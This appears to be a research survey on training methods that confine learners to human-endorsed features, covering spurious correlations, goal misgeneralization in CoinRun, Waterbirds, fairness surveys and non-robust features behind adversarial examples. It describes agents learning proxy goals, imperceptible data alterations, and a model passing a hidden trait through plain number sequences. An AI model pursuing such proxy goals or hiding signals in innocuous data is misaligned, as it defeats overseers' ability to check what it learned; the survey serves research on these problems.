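# Training methods that restrict learners to human-endorsed features

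## Why training data leaves a learner's goal open

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write it by hand. In supervised learning, engineers collect inputs such as photographs, label each one with the correct answer, and adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, often a game or a simulation, and training strengthens whatever behaviour brings reward. Both methods learn from limited experience, and usually more than one rule or goal fits that experience equally well. Some of these rules rely on patterns that people cannot see, or would not accept as reasons if they could. Several kinds of training method try to prevent this by confining learners to features that people endorse.

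A feature is any property of an input that a model can compute and use to predict an answer or choose an action, such as the outline of a bird or the word "never" in a sentence. A core feature determines the correct answer even when conditions change. A spurious feature is correlated with the correct answer in the training data but may not be elsewhere. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A model that uses the drain to detect a collapsed lung does well on those images but badly on images of untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

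The consistent set, which learning theorists call the version space, contains all the rules or goals that fit the training data equally well. A distinguishing input is one on which two members of the set give different answers. Goal ambiguity is how differently members of the set would act on the inputs a model receives after training. If the training data contain no distinguishing inputs, more data of the same kind will not reduce goal ambiguity.

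### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It received a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, and no other rewards. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to the end wall.

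The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result held across ten training runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in every level the agent had seen, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

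Besides "go right", the training data also fitted the goal of reaching the tall wall beside the coin. The team tested whether the agent was heading for the wall by making it permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. So two parts of the same trained system had apparently learned different goals that fitted the training data, neither of which was the intended one.

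The agent went for the coin far more often when just 2% of training levels were distinguishing inputs, with the coin placed randomly. Such a small share may not be enough in other tasks. In a related experiment, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

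### Birds and their backgrounds

Waterbirds is a popular test dataset in supervised learning. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that the 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

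A standard neural network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on these images got 97.3% of test images right on average, with the groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0% on its worst group. More recently, *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reported similar accuracies of 97.3% on landbirds on land and 56.5% on waterbirds on land.

The rule "go by the background" fits about 95% of the Waterbirds training images, but 240 images contradict it, so strictly it does not fit the data. For this reason, formal definitions usually allow some error. Lee and colleagues define a near-optimal set, which contains every function whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Whether the background rule belongs to this set depends on the choice of ε. The background-swapping paper also uses a harder version of the task, in which the model trains only on the two large groups.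 In that version the background predicts the label perfectly, so no training image distinguishes going by the background from going by the bird.

### A worked example with four features

Real datasets are too big for anyone to count the rules that fit them, but we can count the rules in a toy case where every input has four yes/no features. A is the feature the designers intend the learner to use, such as the shape of a bird. B is spurious but visible, such as the background. C also predicts the label, but people cannot perceive it; image classifiers do pick up such patterns, including the so-called non-robust features. D is irrelevant. In the training data, A, B and C always equal the label, while D varies.

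Four yes/no features, A, B, C and D, make 16 possible inputs. Training includes only the four in which A, B and C are all "yes" or all "no", with D either way. A rule is a full list of yes/no answers, one for each of the 16 inputs. The labels fix four of those answers and leave twelve free, so 2 to the power 12, or 4,096, rules fit the data perfectly. A million more training examples would repeat the same four inputs and so would not eliminate any of these rules.

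If we now forbid C, a rule's answer can never change when only C changes. Inputs that differ only in C then count as one case, which leaves eight cases. The labels settle the four cases in which A and B agree. The other four are open, so 2 to the power 4, or 16, rules remain. These include "follow A", "follow B", "yes if either A or B is yes", and odder rules in which D determines the answer whenever A and B conflict. If we also forbid B, only the four combinations of A and D remain. The training data include labels for all four, so the only rule left is "follow A".

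Suppose the designers had forbidden A and C instead. Four cases would again remain, all labeled in the data, and the only rule left would be "follow B", which is wrong on every input where A and B differ. Both restrictions leave a single rule that fits the training data perfectly, so a restriction can narrow the set of hypotheses without keeping the right one. Because the labels don't distinguish "follow A" from "follow B", the knowledge that A was the feature to keep has to come from somewhere else, in practice from people.

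A single extra label can also narrow the choice of rules considerably, depending on which rules remain. If an input with A "yes" and the other three "no" is labelled "yes", that eliminates both "follow B" and "follow C". But it eliminates only half of the full set of 4,096 rules. The other 2,048 also give "yes" on this input, and nearly all of them are irregular rules that are right by chance. Lee and colleagues illustrate the optimistic case with cows photographed on grass and camels photographed on sand. Once a learner has both an animal classifier and a background classifier, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them.

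In the toy case, a learner can ignore B and C without losing accuracy, since A predicts the label perfectly by itself. With real data, ignoring spurious features can lower accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish cases where a good rule and a bad one perform equally well on the training distribution from cases where the bad one performs better. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignores them will probably score lower on data of that kind. How much accuracy a method loses by removing spurious features depends on which case applies.

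### Which member the learner ends up with

Every learning procedure favours some of the rules that fit its training data over others, a tendency researchers call its inductive bias. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary training as converging on the hypothesis most in line with that bias. If the bias happens to favour the core feature, ambiguity in the data does no harm.

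The bias is hard to predict. In another of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of particular colours and shapes, tested them on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape tended to influence their choices more than colour did. They also found that agents trained to seek one object and then a different one kept some of their preference for the first object's features. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of the training stages could change the final preferences considerably.

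D'Amour and colleagues found that even arbitrary training choices, such as the random seed, can affect how a model behaves. They retrained practical systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, varying only such choices. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data barely changed, but behaviour on specially designed tests varied noticeably from run to run. Held-out accuracy could hardly have revealed these differences, since the models were by construction about equally accurate on that data.

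### Three ways to measure goal ambiguity

The simplest measure of how open the training data leaves a learner's goal is the size of the set of goals consistent with that data. It works for toy cases, but it gives harmless and disastrous variations equal weight.

A more informative measure is the disagreement rate, the share of new inputs on which the candidate hypotheses differ (some papers call it the mix rate). In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) calculated two related quantities for models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, using COMPAS, a widely studied set of US criminal records. They considered every simple linear model whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's. Switching from the best model to one of these models could change the prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one of these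 models gave a different prediction from the best model.

Marx and colleagues counted disagreements on the training data, where their number is limited. Two yes/no models can differ on a case only if one of them gets it wrong, so the share of disagreements is at most twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerance. When several rules fit the training data perfectly, that limit is zero, and the rules can disagree only on inputs outside the training data. Lee and colleagues therefore compare hypotheses by their predictions on a batch of unlabelled new inputs, and treat any two that agree on the whole batch as the same. How much ambiguity this method finds depends on the batch. For example, a batch containing only landbirds on forest backgrounds would show no ambiguity in Waterbirds.

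For safety, the most important measure is the loss if the learner picks up the worst member of the set. For agents, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) expresses this loss as regret, which is the reward the best possible policy would earn in a situation minus the reward the actual policy earns. The paper considers a proxy goal that favours much the same behaviour as the true goal in training. A game level counts as distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy has regret greater than a threshold C under the true goal.

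Abdel Sadek and colleagues then prove that training can fail to rule out the proxy when distinguishing levels are too rare. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training accepts any policy within ε of the best average. If distinguishing levels make up no more than a share ε of training, then training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. If they make up a share β of the situations after training, that policy loses more than β times C. With β at 90% and C at 0.5, the loss is more than 0.45, nearly half the scale. The theorem shows that training permits such a policy, but whether an agent learns it again depends on inductive bias. They propose training on levels that an adversary picks to maximize regret, which assumes that the designers can generate distinguishing levels and trust the reward in them.

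The four-feature example shows how the measures diverge. In the table, all 16 inputs are equally likely and "follow A" is the correct rule. The disagreement column gives the average disagreement between two rules drawn at random from the set.

| Features forbidden | Rules that fit | Disagreement rate | Error of the worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 37.5% | 75% |
| C | 16 | 25% | 50% |
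| B and C | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| A and C | 1 | 0% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the set has one rule and no disagreement, the best possible result on two of the three measures. But the worst-case error is the same as it was with 16 rules, because forbidding A eliminated every rule except "follow B", which was the worst of the 16.

### Why experiments report accuracy instead

Nobody can list all the rules that a large neural network might learn, and finding the worst one would require knowing the right answer on every input where the rules disagree. So experimenters mostly train one model, or a handful, and test on data where a known spurious feature no longer correlates with the label. They report either accuracy on examples drawn under changed conditions (out-of-distribution accuracy) or accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst (worst-group accuracy). In the Waterbirds dataset, that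 subgroup is usually waterbirds pictured on land.

These numbers are a reasonable stand-in, and they can reveal differences that average accuracy hides. Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average test accuracy of 97.3% when trained with standard settings, 95.7% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 93.8% with training cut short. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, 21.3% and 6.7%, respectively, and the last model was not far from classifying by background alone.

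The stand-in covers only the groups that someone thought to define. In the toy case, testers who know about B but not C would build a test in which A and B differ but C still matches A. A model that had learned "follow C" would score 100% in every group. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a related result about methods that train for the worst case over a list of known groups. However the population is divided, there is at least one group for which, if it is left off the list, either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for them does worse on the missing group than ordinary training would. They call this an existence result, so it does not imply that every omitted group suffers.

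Worst-group accuracy can mislead even when the groups are known. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of one leading method fell by about 34.7%. A model might also do badly on waterbirds on land because there are only 56 training images of them, not because it relies on spurious features. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that worst-group accuracy drops as the number of groups grows, even if nothing else changes, because the minimum of many noisy numbers tends to be lower than the minimum of a few.

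Rankings of methods are even less reliable. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results across several test sets and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. This seems to be partly because the benchmarks measure different things. By Bell and colleagues' index, spurious features account for much of the difficulty of Waterbirds but are not the main difficulty in NICO++. Good performance on one benchmark shows only that a method can remove one kind of spurious feature from one kind of data.

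### Removing hypotheses, or keeping several

Designers who cannot determine the learner's goal with more data have two broad strategies. One is to remove hypotheses during training by preventing or penalizing the use of certain features. This can work even when no input distinguishes the hypotheses, as in the toy case when B and C were off limits. But the result will reflect any mistakes people make about which features to rule out.

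The other approach is to keep several hypotheses until an input turns up that distinguishes them and someone can label it. One way to do this is with an ensemble, a group of models trained to fit the same data in different ways. Lee and colleagues argue for this approach on the basis that the training data give no reason to prefer one member of the set. Benoit and colleagues add that the right hypothesis has to be among those kept.

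Someone also has to know the right label. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that trains on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training. They differ only on inputs that would fool the engineer, so the engineer cannot use those inputs to choose between them.

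## What it means for people to endorse a feature

In the four-feature example, the data could not show that A was the feature to keep, so people had to supply that knowledge. Someone who picks A might mean that she can see it, that she can describe it, that it seems a sensible reason for the answer, that it really is connected with the answer, or that she built the system to use it. Researchers often fail to distinguish these meanings. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the objections to spurious correlations in 287 papers. The most common objection was that the correlations fail on new data (44% of papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), social harm (28%) and unlikeness to human reasoning (18%). Some papers raised several of these objections. Only 4% relied on the statisticians' definition of a spurious correlation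 as one that is not causal.

### Five properties

People can perceive a feature if, shown pairs of inputs that differ in it, they can tell which is which more often than chance. By this test, people can perceive snow in a photograph but not a minute change in the brightness of every pixel.

People can name a feature if one person can describe it well enough for another to sort inputs using only the description. A feature can be perceptible without being nameable. For example, many people can recognise a friend's walk from a distance but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

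People endorse a feature in the strict sense when they judge it relevant, meaning that they accept it as a proper reason for the answer once they know what the feature is and what the decision is for. Their judgment depends on the task. Bell and Wang discuss a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which an angler poses with a tench. The possible labels include "tench" but not "angler", so only the fish counts as relevant.

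A feature is causally tied to the right answer if deliberately changing one would change the other. In Bell and Wang's counterexample, the brightness of the night and the height of the tide both follow the phase of the moon. Brightness predicts the tide fairly well, but lighting the beach with floodlights would not change the tide. A causal tie is not always enough to make a feature trustworthy. The chest drain is causally tied to a collapsed lung, since the collapse causes doctors to insert one, but it is not a core feature, because untreated patients have none.

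Finally, a feature is intended if the designers meant the model to rely on it. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a task in which the model has to recognise computer-drawn scenes that contain a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training scenes, the large cubes are all grey. Size is the right feature only because the designers wrote the rule that way, since nothing in the pictures makes it a better reason than colour.

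### Four hard examples

The table applies these tests to four features that a learner might pick up.

| Feature and task | Can people perceive it? | Can they name it? | Do they judge it relevant? | Is it causally tied to the answer? | Did designers intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, for telling wolves from huskies | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The end wall in CoinRun, for finding the coin | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, until the coin moves | No | No |
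| Fur or skin texture, for recognising animals | Yes | Mostly | Disputed | Yes | Seldom stated |
| Signs of race in medical scans, for diagnosis | Apparently not | No | Mostly not | Not established | No |

The snow example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature. After the researchers showed them which parts of each photograph had driven the prediction, 25 mentioned the snow and only three trusted the classifier. The students could see the snow from the start, but many did not know the classifier was using it, and people cannot reject a feature if they don't know it is in use.

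In CoinRun, someone who had watched only the training levels might well endorse heading for the end wall, since the coin was always beside it. Like the agent, that person would never have seen a level where the coin was somewhere else.

Texture is harder to classify. Bell and Wang quote an influential argument that a rule based on texture alone, ignoring shape, misses what object recognition means for human vision. They also quote other researchers who list both texture and backgrounds as "non-essential". But a leopard's coat is part of the leopard, unlike the snow behind a wolf. The main objection to texture is that people don't rely on it as much, which is weaker than objecting that it gives wrong answers. Bell and Wang add that human vision varies between cultures, and that most psychological research draws on a narrow range of societies.

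### Recovering race from medical scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from datasets they had not trained on, and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists widely believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images, though the paper reports this as a common belief, not a test result.

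The obvious explanations left most of the networks' accuracy unexplained. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. The networks also predicted race well from X-rays filtered to leave only fine detail, even when the researchers, some of them radiologists, could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

The result may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not carry over well between institutions. The paper attributes the predictions of race to other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a mixture of such characteristics could partly explain their own result,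 but nobody has been able to name the feature the networks use to predict race.

The race signal in X-rays is not spurious by the most common standard in Bell and Wang's review, which is whether a correlation holds on new data. The objections are that radiologists consider race irrelevant to most readings of scans, and that a diagnostic model could use the signal in ways that harm some patients. People probably mind these problems more than the fact that humans can't see the signal. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that networks can also predict blood pressure and the risk of major cardiac events from photographs of the retina, and many patients would presumably welcome a test based on that.

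### Marking a region does not pick out a feature

People often tell a model what to use by marking part of the input. Stammer and colleagues illustrate a problem with this using ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A simple network scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images, so it had evidently learned to go by colour. The researchers then produced an attribution map, which scores each part of an image by how much it seems to have contributed to the output, for a zero that had the colour of the training nines and that the network had classified as a nine. The map highlighted the digit, which is the part a person would want the network to use, even though the network was evidently relying on the digit's colour.

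Shape, colour and texture are different functions of the same pixels, and a map or a mask can only select pixels. Suppose someone marks the digit, and training penalises the network for any sensitivity to pixels outside the mark. A rule that averages the colour inside the mark incurs no penalty, but one that traces the digit's outline might, because finding an edge means comparing the pixels on either side of it. In that case the penalty would favour colour, the wrong feature.

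Sometimes a feature isn't confined to a region that people could mark. Gichoya and colleagues divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares and found that removing any one square made little difference to how well race could be predicted. In most cases, a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

### What each family of methods enforces

Adversarial training alters each training input, within a small limit, to raise the model's error as much as possible, and trains the model on the altered version. This enforces stability under small changes, which can stop the model from using some features that people cannot perceive. The model can still use snow as a feature, however, because no tiny change to the pixels turns a snowy background green.

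Penalties on input gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each part of the input changes slightly) restrict which part of the input the model can use, but not which features it uses within that part. How much this helps depends on the data. In Waterbirds, the bird and the background occupy different pixels, so location separates the core feature from the spurious one. Stammer and colleagues point out that many earlier test sets were like this, which makes location-based methods look better than they would on datasets like ColorMNIST, where location doesn't separate the two.

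Concept methods require features that people can name. Stammer and colleagues' system first converts a scene into a table of each object's shape, size, colour and material, and then predicts from the table. A user can therefore give it an instruction that no mask could express, such as never to use colour. Without that instruction, the system can still rely on a feature that has a clear name but is the wrong one to use, such as the cubes being grey. The researchers confirmed that systems of this kind do learn such accidental rules.

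An ensemble does not enforce any of the five properties until a person chooses among its members, and that choice depends on which property the person cares about.

Each of these methods enforces an easier-to-compute substitute for a causal tie or the designers' intention, and people have to judge whether the substitute is good enough.

### Whose endorsement counts

People who agree on an answer may disagree about the reasons for it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked 744 annotators to label texts and give rationales by marking the words that supported each label. The annotators came from six groups, defined by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white), and one person from each group annotated each text. All six chose the same label for 209 of 480 customer reviews, 152 of 263 sentences from film reviews and 161 of 500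 common-sense questions.

Even on these texts, the groups marked different words. For example, the answer to a question about where people stand in a line outside is "bus depot", and a person could justify it by marking "people standing", "a line outside" or both. On the reviews, young Black annotators' markings differed most from everyone else's. The words that 16 language models appeared to rely on generally matched the markings of older and white annotators best. Each text had only one annotator per group, so any single disagreement could reflect the individuals rather than their groups, and the evidence for group differences comes from the averages.

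People may find it easier to agree on which features to remove. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to delete words that a classifier should not use to tell Christian writing from atheist writing. Of about 200 words chosen for deletion, at least half the workers picked 174 and all picked 68.

People also disagree about which features are fair to use in decisions about people. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to base bail decisions on ten kinds of information collected by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Among the 196 recruited through a crowdsourcing site, about 95% accepted the use of current charges and of the defendant's own criminal record, a much higher share than for any other feature. Respondents were almost evenly split on personality,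 with 46% considering its use fair and 44% considering it unfair.

The researchers also had respondents rate each feature on eight properties, including relevance, reliability, privacy and whether it causes the outcome. A single simple model using only those ratings predicted with 88% accuracy whether a respondent would call a feature fair. This suggests most respondents reasoned in much the same way but held different beliefs, particularly about what causes what. If so, better evidence about causes could settle some disputes that appear to be about moral values.

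People are less likely to accept all of a model's features when it uses many. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) defines the fairness of a model's process as the share of people who accept every feature it uses. If each of ten features had 90% support and people's objections were independent, only about 35% of people would accept all ten. The result also depends on who is asked. In the paper's survey, very conservative respondents accepted the features more readily than very liberal ones did.

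### Endorsement that changes with information

People also change their minds. *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (Pierson, 2017) surveyed students in two computer science classes over time and found that discussion could shift their views. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) tested the effect of information with a randomised experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Participants chose between a pretrial risk-assessment tool that ignored a defendant's race and one that considered it. Of those given no further information, 76% strongly preferred the race-blind tool and 90% preferred it at least slightly.

 

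Other participants first read a short passage arguing that a race-blind tool can overstate the risk posed by Black defendants, because police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go. Their average answer was statistically indistinguishable from no preference. Computer scientists and practising lawyers shifted by similar amounts. The passage gave only one side of the argument, so persuasion as well as reflection may have contributed to the shift.

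Whether people endorse a feature depends on who they are, what the task is and what they know. A mask or a list of banned features records only one combination of the three. The reasons people give may not show how firm their judgement is. Participants who rejected the use of race often called it immoral in itself, and hardly any mentioned outcomes, yet reading a passage about outcomes changed the average judgement.

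## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers often rely on patterns that people cannot see. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on adversarial examples.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, though a person would not. Attackers usually make one with projected gradient descent. They calculate how a slight change in each pixel's brightness would affect the model's error, then adjust every pixel slightly to raise the error. They repeat these steps, shrinking the total change whenever it exceeds a preset limit. In a targeted attack, they instead adjust the pixels to push the model towards a particular wrong answer, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.

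The changes that fool a network can be tiny. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their larger limit on the changes was an overall distance of 0.5 between the original and altered images, which allows an average change of less than 1% of the brightness range if spread evenly over the image. A standard network classified 95.25% of the ordinary test images correctly, but none of those altered within this limit.

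Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples arise because the model has learned features that really predict the label, though a small change to the input can reverse them. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as defects in the model, caused by too little data or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

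Their definitions cover problems with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is a function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. E stands for the average over the data, and δ for a change to the input within the permitted limit.

- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some positive number ρ. In words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
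- It is robustly useful if E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some positive number γ. The feature still tends to match the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second even with γ set to zero.

A non-robust feature can be an excellent predictor, as a simplified version of a model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse shows. Suppose a program takes two independent measurements of each image. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is just 0.05. An attacker can shift either measurement by up to 0.2.

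| Measurement | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.71 | 0.57 | 84% | 79% |
| Faint | 0.89 | −0.89 | 98% | 2% |

The most accurate rule for combining the two measurements gives the faint one 40 times the weight of the strong one and is right 98.7% of the time. If the attacker shifts only the faint measurement, accuracy drops to 9%. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered data, so it does not discourage this rule.

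### A training set without non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues then tried to separate the two kinds of feature in real photographs. For their first experiment, they started with an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. For each training image, they recorded the numbers that the network's final layer uses to choose a class. They then adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen training image until the network produced nearly the same numbers for it, and gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Features that the network does not use should stay roughly as they were in the randomly chosen image, so they should not predict the new label.

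The researchers trained a new network on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one.

| Training | Unaltered test images | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
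| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data gave an ordinarily trained network considerable resistance to attack, so the vulnerability does not come from the training procedure alone. The control also lost more than seven points of ordinary accuracy, which suggests that most of the loss in the third row came from rebuilding the images rather than removing non-robust features.

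The resistance may be weaker than these figures suggest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built similar training sets and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks. They also used a different kind of limit, which let every pixel value change by up to 4/255. They report about 12% accuracy for one such network under attack, and conclude that cleaning the data is not enough to make a model robust.

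### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse, leaving only non-robust features to match the labels correctly. They chose a wrong class for each training image, altered the image within the 0.5 limit until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like normal photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on only this dataset and tested it on unaltered photographs with the true labels.

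When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. It scored 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of nine kinds of animal. The altered images must have contained something that also predicts the class of ordinary photographs.

In another version, the wrong class was always the next one on the list, so every deer had the label "dog". Two rules fit this dataset. A network could label anything that looks like a deer "dog", or it could label images by the faint dog pattern that the attack added. An ordinary photograph of a deer distinguishes the two rules, because the first labels it "dog" and the second labels it "deer". On CIFAR-10 test images, the network gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class on the list 16.2% of the time. On Restricted ImageNet, it gave the true class 64.4% of the time.

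So the network relied more on the invisible features than on the visible ones, even though both predicted the training labels. The attack had made the invisible features unusually strong, so the result doesn't show how heavily networks rely on them in normal training. The result depended on non-robust features. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations, the new network gave the true class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time.

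The same idea could explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the dataset with shifted labels. The designs that learned the most from this dataset were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### More ambiguity, and no visible sign of it

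In ordinary photographs, the shape of a deer and the invisible deer pattern both predict the label "deer", so a network can fit the data by using either one or many mixtures of the two. The invisible pattern corresponds to feature C in the four-feature example, and these rules give different labels only when something changes the pattern but not the shape. An attacker can do this deliberately, and a new camera or image format might do it by accident. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can also mislead standard networks on unaltered photographs, including some that adversarially trained networks classify correctly.

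Someone looking through Waterbirds would soon notice that most of the waterbirds are on water, but they could not find a non-robust feature by looking. If an attacker could imperceptibly alter every training image and leave the correct labels in place, a network trained on the images should give a wrong class of the attacker's choosing 43.7% of the time. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) derives this from the shifted-label result by symmetry. A person checking the dataset would see normal photographs with correct labels.

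Something similar can happen with text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote continuations of number sequences. A second model, trained further on those numbers alone, sometimes became obsessed with cats too, although nobody reading the numbers would have seen any connection to cats. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute method of further training, so other methods may not produce it.

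### Bugs or features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several responses to the paper. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways an adversarial example could arise. The network might give weight to a quirk that predicts nothing in new images, which would be a bug, or to a pattern that does predict the label. A new network trained on adversarial examples of the first kind would learn only the quirk and do badly on ordinary photographs. The researchers did not mean to claim that every adversarial example is of the second kind, or that the data are the only cause.

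*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found a weakness in the experiment with random labels. An attack aimed at "cat" may also very slightly strengthen a picture's robust cat features. With random labels, no stronger visible signal contradicts this faint one, so a network can learn from it. A simple linear model using only ten robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random-label set, well above guessing, and 6.81% after training on the shifted-label set, below guessing. The shifted-label result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, despite its lower accuracy.

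The labels may also have carried information about the network that helped to produce them. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, then collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers, leaving the pixels unaltered. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the real test set. Wallace concluded that the new network was partly recovering the old one from its mistakes, which is known as distillation, and that the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues were a special case of this. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network learns the old one's features, which is what they had claimed. For example, if a half-trained network labelled a horse on grass as a frog, the new network could learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs.

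Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of invisible features, since a green background is easy to see. The case for invisible features depends on the small size of the alterations and on the control with the adversarially trained network.

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He designed an attack that fools one network but not ten others trained separately on the same data. These examples fooled a newly trained network 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the standard attack. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network mostly learned the visible rule. It gave the true class for 2.8% of test images, compared with 33.2% when he used standard attacks.

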